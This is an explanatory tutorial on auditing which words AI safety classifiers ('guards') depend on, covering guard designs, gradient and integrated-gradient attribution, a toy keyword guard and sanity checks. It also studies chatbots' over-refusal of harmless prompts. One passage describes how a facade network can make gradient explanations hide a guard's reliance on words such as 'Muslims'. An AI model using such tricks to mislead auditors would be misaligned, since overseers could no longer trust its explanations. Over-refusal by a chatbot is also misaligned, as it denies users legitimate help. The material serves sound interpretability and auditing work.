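# Finding out which words a safety classifier depends on: attribution, probing and causal interventions

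## Safeguard models and what it means to depend on a keyword

A safeguard model, or guard for short, is a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots often use one guard to check what users type (the prompt) and another to check what the chatbot writes back (the response). When a guard returns "unsafe", the system can block the message or replace it with a refusal.

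A guard can let harmful text through or block harmless text, and reducing the first error usually increases the second. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 chatbots, checking both prompts and responses in English with the guard Llama Guard 3 cut violations of the safety policy by 86 percent and roughly doubled refusals of harmless requests.

Some harmless requests contain a word that sounds dangerous. A standard example is "How do I kill a Python process?", where Python is a programming language and killing a process means stopping a running program. If a guard blocks this question, the obvious suspicion is that it reacted to "kill". Researchers can check this in several ways, which sometimes give conflicting results. They can compute a score for each word of the input, train a second classifier on the network's internal numbers, or change the word or the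 network and see whether the verdict changes.

### From text to verdict

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) set out the design that most later guards follow in *Llama Guard*. They further trained Llama 2, a general language model with seven billion parameters, on labeled prompts and responses. The guard's input has four parts: a policy with numbered categories of harm, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's, the conversation itself, and a description of the output format. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from the zoo. The correct output is "safe" for the prompt and "unsafe" for the response, followed by the code for criminal planning.

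The guard produces this answer the way any language model produces text, by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so the probabilities at the first output position already give the decision. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) shrank a later version to run on a phone. They found that the guard used only 20 of its roughly 128,000 possible output tokens, so they removed the output layer's connections to the rest.

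ShieldGemma, Google's guard, answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a text violates a given principle. The ShieldGemma Team (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, turn the two answers into a probability of violation:

$$p = \frac{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \alpha}{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \exp(LL(\text{No})/T) + 2\alpha}$$

LL is the log likelihood of the token, T is a temperature that sharpens or flattens the result, and α pulls it toward one half. For their benchmark results the team set T to 1 and α to 0, which leaves the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". With those settings the log-odds come out very simply:

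$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = LL(\text{Yes}) - LL(\text{No})$$

Either p or s can serve as the verdict score, the number behind the guard's label, but the choice affects how important a word appears to be. Suppose a guard is 99.9 percent sure that a prompt is unsafe, which is a log-odds score of about 6.9. Removing one word lowers that score by 2, a large change, but the probability only falls to 99.3 percent. The word would therefore seem to have almost no effect if we measured only the change in probability.

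A threshold then converts the score into a verdict. The usual default is a probability of 0.5, or log-odds of zero, but operators can change it. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a guard for Bangla that refuses prompts scoring 0.43 or more in its research setting, with an alternative threshold of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more harm. With the same network, a word that raises a prompt's score from 0.33 to 0.38 changes the verdict at the 0.35 threshold but not at 0.43.

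Guards that check a response while the chatbot is still writing it produce a score at every token, so they need a further rule for when to flag the response. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) flags a response after one token with a very high score, or after two consecutive tokens above a lower threshold, and the flag then stays on. Each score is the probability that the whole response up to that point is unsafe, so the sequence of scores doesn't reliably show which words raised it. A jump at "kill" may be due as much to the ten words before it.

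What counts as "unsafe" depends on the policy. Inan and colleagues built this into training by deleting the violated category from the policy text in some examples and changing the correct answer to "safe". In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2025) added a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The largest Qwen3Guard model's F1 score, which reflects both missed harms and false alarms, was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on prompts from the ToxicChat benchmark, but 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on prompts from another benchmark, Aegis. The team attributes this to the benchmarks' creators drawing the line in different places. So a guard that flags a borderline prompt containing an alarming word may just be applying a stricter policy than the auditor had in mind.

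### The kinds of guard

Many toxicity classifiers build on BERT, a fairly small language model from 2018 that turns a text into vectors instead of continuing it. A final layer converts those vectors into a score for each label. These classifiers typically don't take a written policy as input, but learn one from the labels in their training data. Prompt Guard, which Meta released alongside Llama 3, is a similar classifier with 86 million parameters for detecting attempts to override a chatbot's instructions.

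Language-model guards are much larger, and they dominate the current generation, according to the survey in *Opir* (2026). Examples include Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, is trained to classify three things at once: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal (Rao, Han and colleagues, *WildGuard*, 2024). The input to these guards includes the policy or task instructions, so a method that scores every input token will also score any words such as "violence" and "weapons" in the policy.

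A guard can also be a probe, a small classifier trained on a chatbot's activations instead of on text. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the chatbot computes for each token at each layer as it processes a prompt. A word can affect the probe's verdict only through its effect on these activations. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares a detector that uses activations with four guards that see only raw text, among them Llama Guard 3. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard also attaches small classifiers to a vector inside a network, but that network is the guard's own, not the chatbot's.

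### Evidence, and the reason for a verdict

"Kill" is evidence of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it appears in 4 percent of unsafe prompts and 0.5 percent of safe ones. Seeing it should then multiply the odds of "unsafe" by 8. Suppose also that "Python process" is a thousand times more common in safe prompts than in unsafe ones. If we start from even odds and treat the two clues as independent, the odds that the question about the Python process is unsafe are 8 to 1,000. A guard that worked this way would use the word "kill", and removing the word would lower its "unsafe" score, but the verdict would be "safe" either way.

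Conversely, a guard that blocks the question may have reacted to something other than "kill". Perhaps "Python" pushed it toward classifying the question as cruelty to animals. One way to find out is to ask "How do I stop a Python process?" and compare the results.

A guard shows keyword dependence when changing a word changes its verdict but not the correct label. Changing "How do I kill my neighbor?" to "How do I thank my neighbor?" does change the correct label, so the guard should switch from unsafe to safe.

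This sort of error first raised concern in chatbots as well as guards. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a set of safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones, found that several leading chatbots refused many of them, and attributed this to "lexical overfitting", meaning too much sensitivity to certain words. That is a reasonable guess from the pattern of refusals, but it is a claim about what happens inside the models, and it is easy to confuse with two weaker claims.

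The weakest is that the word correlates with the label in the training data. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, measured this for guards with a statistic called local mutual information:

$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

Here w is a word and y a label. The logarithm is positive when the label is more common among texts containing the word than it is overall. The factor in front weights the result by how often the word and label occur together, so common words rank highest. In WildGuard's training data, the five tokens most strongly tied to "safe" were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can", because the safe examples tend to be questions and the harmful ones tend to be commands, such as "Write a blog post...". Each of these tokens is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without determining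 it.

Developers know about shortcuts and try to prevent them, with varying success. The Qwen Team paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the guard would not learn to treat "make" as unsafe. This works for "make", but "bomb" still appears only in the unsafe prompt, and the same team generated other training prompts by asking for words such as "bomb" and "TNT". *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) goes further and matches each type of harmful prompt with harmless ones on the same topic, using the same alarming vocabulary where possible. Its stated aim is to leave intent as the only thing the guard can learn from. This seems too optimistic, because the harmless prompts all take one of nine fixed angles, including legal, historical and journalistic ones, and a guard could learn the vocabulary of those angles instead.

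A somewhat stronger claim is that the guard encodes the word, meaning that its activations carry the information that the word is present. For a guard that reads text, this is close to trivial in the early layers, since the word's own vector is part of the input. It is more interesting in the late layers, near the verdict, but even there a network can carry information that has no effect on its output.

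Only the strongest claim, that the verdict depends on the word, is keyword dependence. The weaker ones don't establish it. A guard may ignore a correlation in its training data because it found something better to go on. It may also depend on a word that its safety training data never tied to either label, since a language-model guard learned a great deal about words before anyone trained it to be a guard. Settling the matter takes an intervention: change the word, hold the rest fixed, and look at the verdict. (Tasawong and colleagues did intervene, and concluded that current guards do depend on such words.)

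### Attending to a word, and explaining a verdict

The phrase "attend to" has a technical meaning and an everyday one, which are easily confused. A transformer, the type of network behind all these guards, repeatedly updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of other tokens' vectors. The weights are called attention weights, and they can be inspected directly. In everyday use, saying that a guard attends to "kill" means that the word influences its decision. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), on guards that first write down the user's intent, reports that one version "over-attends" to keywords on benign prompts. The term probably has its everyday sense there, since the evidence offered is a set of example outputs. A large attention weight does not by itself show influence on the verdict, so it is safer to use "attention" for the weights and "depends on" for the influence.

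An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it looks sensible to a person. For the blocked Python question, the explanation "the guard reacted to 'kill'" is highly plausible, but whether it is faithful depends on the guard. People tend to check explanations by looking at them, which only tests plausibility.

Some guards now generate explanations for their labels. The one in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) has to quote the exact unsafe words or phrase whenever it labels a prompt unsafe. When it labels a prompt safe, the explanation is always "safe prompt", so it cannot show that the label depended on, for example, a question mark. The quoted phrase is also a model output, so the guard could learn to quote the words that human readers would pick even when its label depends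 on something else.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 guards can point to the evidence for their verdicts. Three large models labeled the texts and extracted supporting passages, and human annotators handled the cases where no passage could be verified. The guard that did best at finding evidence, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 88.3 out of 100 on verdicts about prompts but only 11.7 on evidence for them. The evidence score measures agreement with annotators, which is plausibility. A guard could score badly because it bases its verdict on the wrong words, or because it uses the right ones but is poor at quoting them.

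### Necessity and sufficiency

A word can be "important" to a verdict because changing it would remove the verdict (necessity) or because its presence alone would produce the verdict (sufficiency). *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with the sentence "I hate women". For a perfect detector of hate speech, "women" should be fairly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not sufficient, because merely mentioning women is not hateful.

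They define both as probabilities. Let f be the guard's verdict, let a be the word at position i of the input x, and let a′ be a replacement for it. Let c be a text drawn at random from the neighborhood of x, that is, from texts similar to it. For an unsafe verdict, the definitions are:

$$N = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) = \text{unsafe's opposite} \,\big|\, c_i = a,\ f(c) = \text{unsafe}\big)$$

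$$S = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = \text{unsafe} \,\big|\, c_i = a',\ f(c) = \text{safe}\big)$$

To test whether a word is necessary for a flag, an experimenter takes similar texts that contain the word and that the guard flags, swaps the word out, and counts how often the flag disappears. To test whether the word is sufficient, the experimenter takes similar texts that lack the word and that the guard passes, puts the word in, and counts how often a flag appears. Both numbers depend on which texts count as similar and which replacements the experimenter allows.

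A word's necessity and sufficiency can differ widely in practice. Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers and used an approximation of these formulas to estimate both quantities on plainly hateful sentences. In one classifier, "women" and "Muslims" had similar necessity, 0.82 and 0.89, but their sufficiency was 0.29 and 0.81. That classifier wrongly flagged 2 percent of neutral or friendly sentences about women and 78 percent of those about Muslims. The high sufficiency of "Muslims" was a warning of this error, but the high necessity of both words didn't indicate a fault, because the target of the abuse is part of what makes it hate speech.

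### A toy guard

It helps to have a guard so simple that nobody can be in doubt about what it computes. Let x₁ be 1 if a prompt contains the trigger word "kill" and 0 if not, and let x₂ do the same for "attack". The verdict score is

$$\text{score} = \min(1,\ x_1 + x_2)$$

and the guard flags anything above 0.5.

| "kill" present (x₁) | "attack" present (x₂) | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | safe |
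| 1 | 0 | 1 | unsafe |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | unsafe |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | unsafe |

The guard gives a score of 1 to a network administrator's harmless question, "How do I kill the process that logs attack traffic?", which contains both keywords. Deleting either "kill" or "attack" leaves the score at 1 because the other word remains, while deleting both lowers it to 0. An auditor who changed one word at a time in this prompt would therefore find no keyword dependence, even though the guard's score depends only on keywords. The same test would reveal the dependence in the question about the Python process, where "kill" is the only keyword.

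The formal definitions don't give a single answer either. The sufficiency of "kill" is 1, since adding it to any prompt the guard passes makes the guard flag it. Its necessity is 0 if the neighborhood contains only the administrator's question, but one half if the neighborhood also contains, equally often, a version without "attack". By symmetry, "attack" gets the same numbers.

An attribution method has to give each word a score, and three different scores could be argued for "kill". It could get 0 because the verdict stays the same without it, 1 because it would have been enough alone, or one half because the two words together account for the whole drop.

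## Gradient saliency and integrated gradients

Two common attribution methods give different results for the administrator's question. Gradient saliency gives "kill" a score of 0, while integrated gradients give it one half. Both rely on gradients, which measure how fast the verdict score changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly. Developers use gradients to train networks, so software for computing them is widely available. But the auditor also needs the guard's weights, so outsiders can't use these methods on a guard that is available only as an online service.

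### From a verdict to a score for each word

The auditor first chooses the quantity to explain. For a guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe", the obvious choice is s, the log-odds of "unsafe" at the first output position.

Each token enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 in the original Llama Guard). Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients, works backward from s through every layer and returns another list of the same length for each token. Each entry is the rate at which s changes as the matching number in the embedding increases, with everything else held fixed.

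The gradient has 4,096 entries per token, which the auditor reduces to one number. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, measures how sensitive the score is to the token. It is never negative, so it can't distinguish a token that pushes the score toward "unsafe" from one that pushes it toward "safe". The mean has a sign, but large positive and negative entries can cancel. The dot product with the embedding, often called gradient-times-input, multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the results. It estimates how much s would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming s changes linearly.

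Suppose a token's embedding is (0.2, −0.1) and its gradient is (3, −4). The gradient's norm is 5, which makes the token look very important. Its mean is −0.5, which makes the token look like mild evidence of safety, while its dot product with the embedding is 1, which makes the token look like some evidence of harm.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, use a version of the dot product that makes the scores in a text add up to one:

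$$a_i = \frac{|\nabla_{x_i} L \cdot x_i|}{\sum_j |\nabla_{x_j} L \cdot x_j|}$$

Here x_i is the embedding of token i and L is the loss, the error measure that training minimizes. The absolute value again discards the sign, so in the question about the Python process, "kill" and "Python" could both get high scores although they push the verdict in opposite directions.

### Saturation

The toy guard's score is min(1, x₁ + x₂). When both keywords are present, the sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1. Slightly changing either input leaves the sum above the cap, so the score stays at 1 and the gradient is 0 for both words, an effect researchers call saturation.

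*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero even though raising x from 0 to 2 changes the output. The toy guard is this function with x₁ + x₂ in place of x. The paper proposes a requirement called sensitivity, which gradients fail. If an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.

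The zero gradient is correct, because a small change to either word doesn't change the guard's output. But like deleting one word at a time, it doesn't reveal that the guard depends on the two keywords.

In a real guard, saturation is usually partial. If the auditor explains the probability p instead of the log-odds, the chain rule multiplies every gradient by p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999 or 0.001. Explaining the log-odds removes this flattening, but the layers inside the network can saturate too.

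### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to measure the gradient at many points on the way from a baseline to the input, not just at the input. The baseline x′ is supposed to stand for the absence of any signal, such as a black image or a text whose embeddings are all zeros. For each number i in the input, and a model F, the score is:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

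As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual text. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the distance that x_i travels. Software replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

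For the toy guard, the path raises both inputs together from 0 to 1, so their sum at position α is 2α. The sum stays below the cap until α reaches one half, so each input has a gradient of 1 up to that point and 0 after it. The average gradient over the path is therefore one half, and since each input travels a distance of 1, "kill" and "attack" each get an attribution of 0.5.

The two scores add up to 1, which is the guard's score for the question minus its score for the baseline. This always holds, apart from the error of the discrete sum, and the property is called completeness:

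$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

To get one score per token, the auditor adds up the scores for all the numbers in the token's embedding. This preserves completeness, which is lost in some implementations that take the L2 norm instead, a habit carried over from plain gradients.

Completeness guarantees the total but not a sensible division of it. A method that split the difference equally among all the tokens, "the" included, would also satisfy it. The equal split between "kill" and "attack" comes from the choice of path, and seemingly small changes to the procedure give other answers for the same guard and the same question:

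| Procedure | "kill" | "attack" | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 0 | 0 | The score is flat there |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | The score rises for half of the path |
| The same with a sum of 5 steps | 0.4 | 0.4 | Only two of the five points lie on the slope |
| A path that adds "kill" first | 1 | 0 | "Kill" alone takes the score to its cap |
| A baseline that already contains "kill" | 0 | 0 | The score is 1 at both ends |
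| One word at a time, the other held fixed | 0 | 0 | The fixed word keeps the score at its cap |

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight-line path because, among methods that follow a single path, it is the only one that always gives equal scores to two inputs with equal values and identical roles. Shapley values, which average over every order in which the words could be added, also respect this symmetry but can give different scores from integrated gradients. In their example, min(x₁, x₂) with inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input because it is smaller along the whole path and so determines the output. Averaging over orders gives each input half the credit. They concede that preferring either answer "seems somewhat subjective".

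Some of the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method satisfying certain axioms did not hold up. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites published counterexamples and gives four sets of axioms that do single out the method. Such proofs show that the method assigns scores by consistent rules, but they don't show that changing a high-scoring word would change the classifier's verdict.

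### Choices that change the answer

The baseline is the hardest choice. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings for text because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, although no real text has embeddings that are all zero. They also advise checking that the model's score at the baseline is near zero. For a guard, the meaning of that check depends on whether the score is a probability or log-odds. A probability near zero means that the guard is confident the baseline is safe, but log-odds near zero mean that it is undecided. Suppose a prompt has log-odds of 2, which is an 88 percent probability of "unsafe". The attributions must sum to 10 if the baseline's log-odds are −8, but only to 2 if they are 0, so a word could look decisive with one baseline and minor with the other.

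Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, compared four baselines on a relative of BERT that rates how goal-directed a text is. The baselines were zeros, the embedding of the mask token (a placeholder for a hidden word), the embedding of the padding token (a filler for short texts), and the average embedding. They then removed the top-scoring words and measured how much the model's output changed. The mask baseline did worst and the other three were nearly equal, though none of the differances was large. However, the mask baseline's attributions came closest to adding up to the correct total. Language-model guards such as Llama Guard have no mask token, so the choice for them is mostly between zeros, padding and an average, and this experiment found little difference among those three.

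The choice between log-odds and probability matters more for integrated gradients than for plain gradients. With plain gradients, using the probability multiplies every token's score in a prompt by the same factor, p(1 − p), which shrinks the scores without changing their order. With integrated gradients, this factor varies along the path. Integrated gradients of the probability therefore give the most weight to the part of the path where p is closest to 0.5, while those of the log-odds weight the whole path evenly, so the two can rank words differently.

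Too few steps make the sum inaccurate, as with the 0.4 in the table. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 percent of the correct value, although a translation system needed up to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off, which would reveal the toy guard's missing 20 percent. Aghababaei and colleagues used 300 steps because adding more hardly reduced the error. Their word-removal results were almost the same from 50 steps upward, so an inexact total doesn't necessarily make the ranking wrong. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is practical for an audit of a few hundred prompts but not for every message that a guard screens.

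A language-model guard reads the user's text inside a template that contains its policy, its instructions and the markers around that text. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) had models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family classify texts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment" and explained the difference between the two logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities). It set the gradients of the instruction tokens to zero so that only the classified text received scores. If the path also varies the template, discarding the template's scores afterward breaks completeness, because the remaining scores no longer add up to the full change in output. The alternative is to keep the template intact in the baseline and blank out only the user's words. Template tokens then don't change along the path, so they get exactly 0, and the remaining scores add up to the difference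 in output between this prompt and an empty one under the same policy. This seems the better comparison for finding keyword dependence.

When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, Aghababaei and colleagues add up the pieces' scores, which preserves the total. For pieces scored 0.8 and −0.5, the sum is 0.3, whereas taking the largest score would give 0.8. Before showing the results to readers, they also set a word's score to zero if its sign conflicts with the overall prediction. This makes the display cleaner but would be a bad idea for a guard. If the guard flagged the question about the Python process, the display would hide the contribution of "Python process", which counted against flagging the question but not enough to prevent it.

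### What researchers have used them for

Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, used integrated gradients to look for the words that make chatbots refuse harmless requests. For each of 25 models, they trained a small classifier on prompts labeled by whether the model had refused them, then computed integrated gradients on the classifier. They divided each token's score by the token's frequency in English, took the top three tokens, and asked GPT-4o-mini to write harmless prompts containing them. The resulting benchmark, OverBench, has 450,000 prompts. The Qwen and Gemma models often reacted to "sneak" and to "ians", the ending of words such as "Asians" and "Christians".

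The attributions explain the small classifier rather than the chatbot, and a classifier can imitate most of a chatbot's refusals while relying on different words. Pu and colleagues measured false refusal rates on the chatbots themselves, so the prompts are useful even if the attributions are unreliable. Showing that the three chosen words caused a refusal would still require testing the same prompt without them.

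Dividing by frequency also strongly affects which tokens the method can find. Suppose "How" has a score of 0.5 and "sneak" a score of 0.1, but "How" is a hundred times as common. After the division, "sneak" scores 20 times as high as "How". This pushes generic words down the list, as intended, but it also means the method will almost never pick out "How" or the question mark, which Tasawong and colleagues found among the tokens most strongly tied to "safe" in WildGuard's training data.

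Gradient-based scores can also be added up over groups of tokens. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) does this separately for the background and the question in a prompt. In a model trained to reason about consequences, the question received clearly more positive attribution than the background, a difference not found in the other versions. The paper treats this focus on the question as a key reason why the training worked, but the scores only show that the two occurred together.

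*First Token Matters* (2026) examines why reasoning models start answering harmful requests. For an ordinary chat model, it attributed the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Okay" to the tokens of the prompt. In the reasoning model, words such as "Write" and "tutorial", and even the line break, received most of the attribution, and "bomb" received much less than in the chat model. This fits the paper's view that the reasoning model attends to the task before the danger. But the paper analyzed the reasoning model's tendency to accept and the chat model's tendency to refuse. If "bomb" pushes both models toward refusal, it would rank lower in an explanation of acceptance anyway, so part of the contrast may come from this mismatch.

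### Do the scores pick out the right words?

In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) compared integrated gradients with their new method of the same name. The new method identifies patterns in how a network's activations change from one token to the next, and ranks tokens by how strongly they contribute to those patterns. The researchers tested both methods on three language models they had trained to classify posts from HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and harmless posts.

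They judged the rankings in two ways. They measured recall, the share of the words GPT-4.1 marked as important that appeared in a method's top ten. They also blanked out a method's top words and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell.

| Classifier | Recall, integrated gradients | Recall, DMDINTEL | Accuracy drop, integrated gradients | Accuracy drop, DMDINTEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 50.7% | 45.5% |
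| Qwen3-4B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 57.0% | 44.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 34.8% | 44.5% |

DMDINTEL agrees with GPT-4.1 more than integrated gradients does on all three classifiers, but this agreement measures only plausibility. Integrated gradients did better on two of the three in the blanking test, which at least involves the classifier. The comparison doesn't include blanking randomly chosen words, so an unknown part of each drop may come from damaging the text.

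In one test, gradient methods were worse than a trained network at finding the parts of a conversation that led to an unsafe answer. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, collected dialogues in which a user gradually leads a chatbot into such an answer. To find the responsible passages, they replaced candidates with neutral text, replayed the conversation, and kept those whose replacement made the outcome much less unsafe. They then tested whether attribution methods could find these passages and the messages that contained them. The trained network ranked both passages and messages better than integrated gradients and gradient-times-input did. On messages, it beat gradient-times-input, the better of the two gradient methods, by 8.4 points.

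Some of that gap is unsurprising, since the trained network learned from labels of the same kind. The targets also differed slightly. The gradient methods explained the probability of the chatbot's exact unsafe answer, while the labels record whether a replayed conversation turned out unsafe, whatever the wording.

Integrated gradients look better in Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues' *GRAINS* (2025), which uses them with only five steps to explain the log probability of a good answer minus that of a bad one. This difference has the same form as a guard's log-odds. On questions about common misconceptions, removing the tokens with the most negative scores made two chat models favor the good answer more, and removing those with the most positive scores made them favor it less. So the signs were right on average for groups of tokens, which is easier than scoring each word correctly.

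### HETA, a variant for models that generate text

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that integrated gradients depend too heavily on the baseline and the path, and can understate influence where the output changes sharply. They designed a replacement for models that produce text one token at a time, as most guards now do. The score of input token i for an output token T is:

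$$\text{Attr}(i \to T) = M_T[i]\,\big(\beta\, S_i + \gamma\, I_i\big)$$

M measures how much information can flow from token i to the output through the attention layers, based on the attention weights and the size of the vectors they carry. S measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes when the token's embedding changes. I is the change in the model's output probabilities when the token is masked. The constants β and γ set the balance between S and I.

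The curvature term is meant to catch words whose gradient is zero at a point on a smooth curve, even though a larger step would change the output. It doesn't help with the toy guard. A flat line has no curvature, so S is 0 for both keywords, and masking one of them leaves the score at 1, so I is also 0. HETA would therefore give both "kill" and "attack" a score of 0, whatever M is. Integrated gradients handle this case better because they also use gradients from outside the flat region.

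Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on question answering and text continuation, not on safety verdicts. In one test they joined an irrelevant story to a science passage containing the answer to a question, and measured how much more attribution fell on the passage than on the story. On a Llama model, HETA scored 5.10 and integrated gradients scored −0.28. HETA's attribution scores are never negative and add up to one, so the measure as published can't exceed 1, and these figures must be on some other scale. The ranking of the methods may well hold, but the size of the advantage is hard to interpret.

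### Sanity checks with random weights

An explanation of a safety classifier should change if the classifier does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in two ways. First, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the saliency map each time. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it had to memorize its training images, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

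Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was randomized. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. Their maps of a bird still looked like a bird after much of the network was randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When pixels were ranked by signed score instead, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

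This happens because both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the bird's outline can show through from the pixels even when the gradient is meaningless. In text, tokens with large embeddings would tend to get large absolute scores from any guard, trained or not. It is therefore safer to look at signed scores and to run the same prompts through a copy of the guard with random upper layers. If "kill" still stands out in that copy, its prominence is weak evidence of what the guard learned.

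Later researchers questioned how much the tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed a modified version of the check on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests on images and text and found that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomized. Failing the tests is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. Passing them doesn't establish much either, since a method can react to every change in the weights and still highlight the wrong word. Detecting that error requires a classifier whose important words are known in advance.

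### Manipulated gradients

Wang and colleagues showed that someone who controls a model can make its gradients highlight almost any words. They trained a second, smaller network, called a facade, to have very large gradients on words they chose while giving every label the same probability. They then added its output to that of a BERT classifier. Because the facade favors no label, the combined model's predictions come from the original classifier, but its gradients come mostly from the facade.

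A function can have steep gradients even though its value barely changes, if it ripples quickly by tiny amounts. For example, 0.001 × sin(1,000,000x) never rises above 0.001, but its slope reaches 1,000.

The combined model made the same prediction as the original on 99 percent of the texts in a sentiment task and 98 percent in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. But its gradient maps were very different. In the sentiment task, the first word of the text had the highest score 8 percent of the time before the manipulation and more than 99 percent afterward. Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier that relied on gender to tell surgeons from other physicians in biographies. Adding a facade lowered the gradient scores of words like "he" and "her" from 15 percent above the average word's score to 56 percent below it. A developer could hide a guard's reaction to "Muslims"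 in the same way, and could scramble the combined weights to make the facade hard to spot.

The manipulation had little effect on integrated gradients. In the sentiment task, the first word ranked highest 2.2 percent of the time before the manipulation and 2.8 percent after. Wang and colleagues credit a property called implementation invariance, which means that two models with identical outputs for every input get identical attributions, however they are built. More intuitively, the ripple's upward and downward slopes largely cancel along a path. But when the experimenters also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 48 percent of the sentiment texts. In the sentence-pair task, the figure was only 6 percent.

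The result matters even when the developer isn't trying to deceive the auditor, which is usually the case, because it shows that good predictions don't guarantee informative gradients. An auditor who suspects manipulation could train the guard a little further to remove the facade, but this changes the guard, so a different saliency map afterward would be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible. Methods such as LIME and SHAP use only the guard's inputs and outputs, not its gradients, so a facade doesn't affect them, although other manipulations can make their results misleading.

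## Attention weights, word deletion, LIME and SHAP

A transformer guard computes attention weights each time it reaches a verdict, so an auditor with access to the network can obtain them with almost no extra computation. Word deletion, LIME and SHAP take more computation but don't require that access. The auditor removes words from a prompt, runs the guard again and measures how the verdict score changes. This works even for a guard available only as an online service, provided the service returns a score.

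### What an attention weight measures

When a transformer updates the vector of token i, it gives each token j a weight:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

The network computes a "query" q from the vector of the token it is updating and a "key" k from the vector of each token it can draw on, both of length d. It also computes a "value" vector v for each token. Token i receives the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. In a language-model guard, the natural weights to look at are those used to update the last token before the answer, because the guard computes "safe" or "unsafe" from that token's vector.

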